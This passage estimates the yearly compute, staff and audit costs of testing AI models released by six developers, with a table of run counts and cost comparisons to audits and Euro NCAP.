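Suppose six developers each release a model every two months, making 36 releases a year. Each model attempts 500 tasks, five times each with a standard scaffold and five times each with the developer's own. That comes to 5,000 runs per release, or 180,000 a year. At $2 a run, slightly more than Kapoor and colleagues paid on average for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the computing would cost $360,000 a year.

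| Tasks | Attempts per task | Scaffolds | Runs a year | Cost at $2 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 36,000 | $72,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 90,000 | $180,000 |
| 500 | 5 | 2 | 180,000 | $360,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 2 | 360,000 | $720,000 |
| 500 | 25 | 2 | 900,000 | $1,800,000 |

Going from 5 passes to 25 is poor value. It costs an extra $1.44 million a year and, if the score from a single pass has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reduces the standard deviation of the average score only from about 0.7 points to 0.3.

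Cutting the number of tasks can make a test useless for comparing agents with similar scores. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, while one with 45 tasks misses a 12-point difference about half the time.

Long tasks could push testing well over budget. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million, one attempt at a hacking exercise with a limit of 100 million tokens could cost up to $100. Ten such exercises with ten attempts each would add only 3,600 runs a year but could cost another $360,000.

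Staff would cost much more than computing. UK AISI allows one to two weeks for light testing, another one to two for tests that need manual work, and several weeks for the deepest tests. Suppose every release gets two weeks of light testing, half get two more weeks of manual work, and six get a further six weeks with outside experts. That adds up to 144 team-weeks. If a team works 46 weeks a year, the sandbox needs at least four teams, and more if several developers release models in the same two weeks.

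Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that rate, 36 audits a year would cost $10.8 million to $21.6 million, which is a rough guide to the full price of testing. It is probably too high for a testing service alone, because an audit covers more than benchmarks. Even that amount is affordable, since six companies paying the lowest contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would raise $60 million a year. In 2025, Euro NCAP rated three times as many cars as these 36 audits, at a broadly similar cost per car.

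These totals don't include testing for changes between releases. A monthly check of each developer's current product, with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and only the developer's own scaffold, would add 36,000 runs and $72,000 a year.
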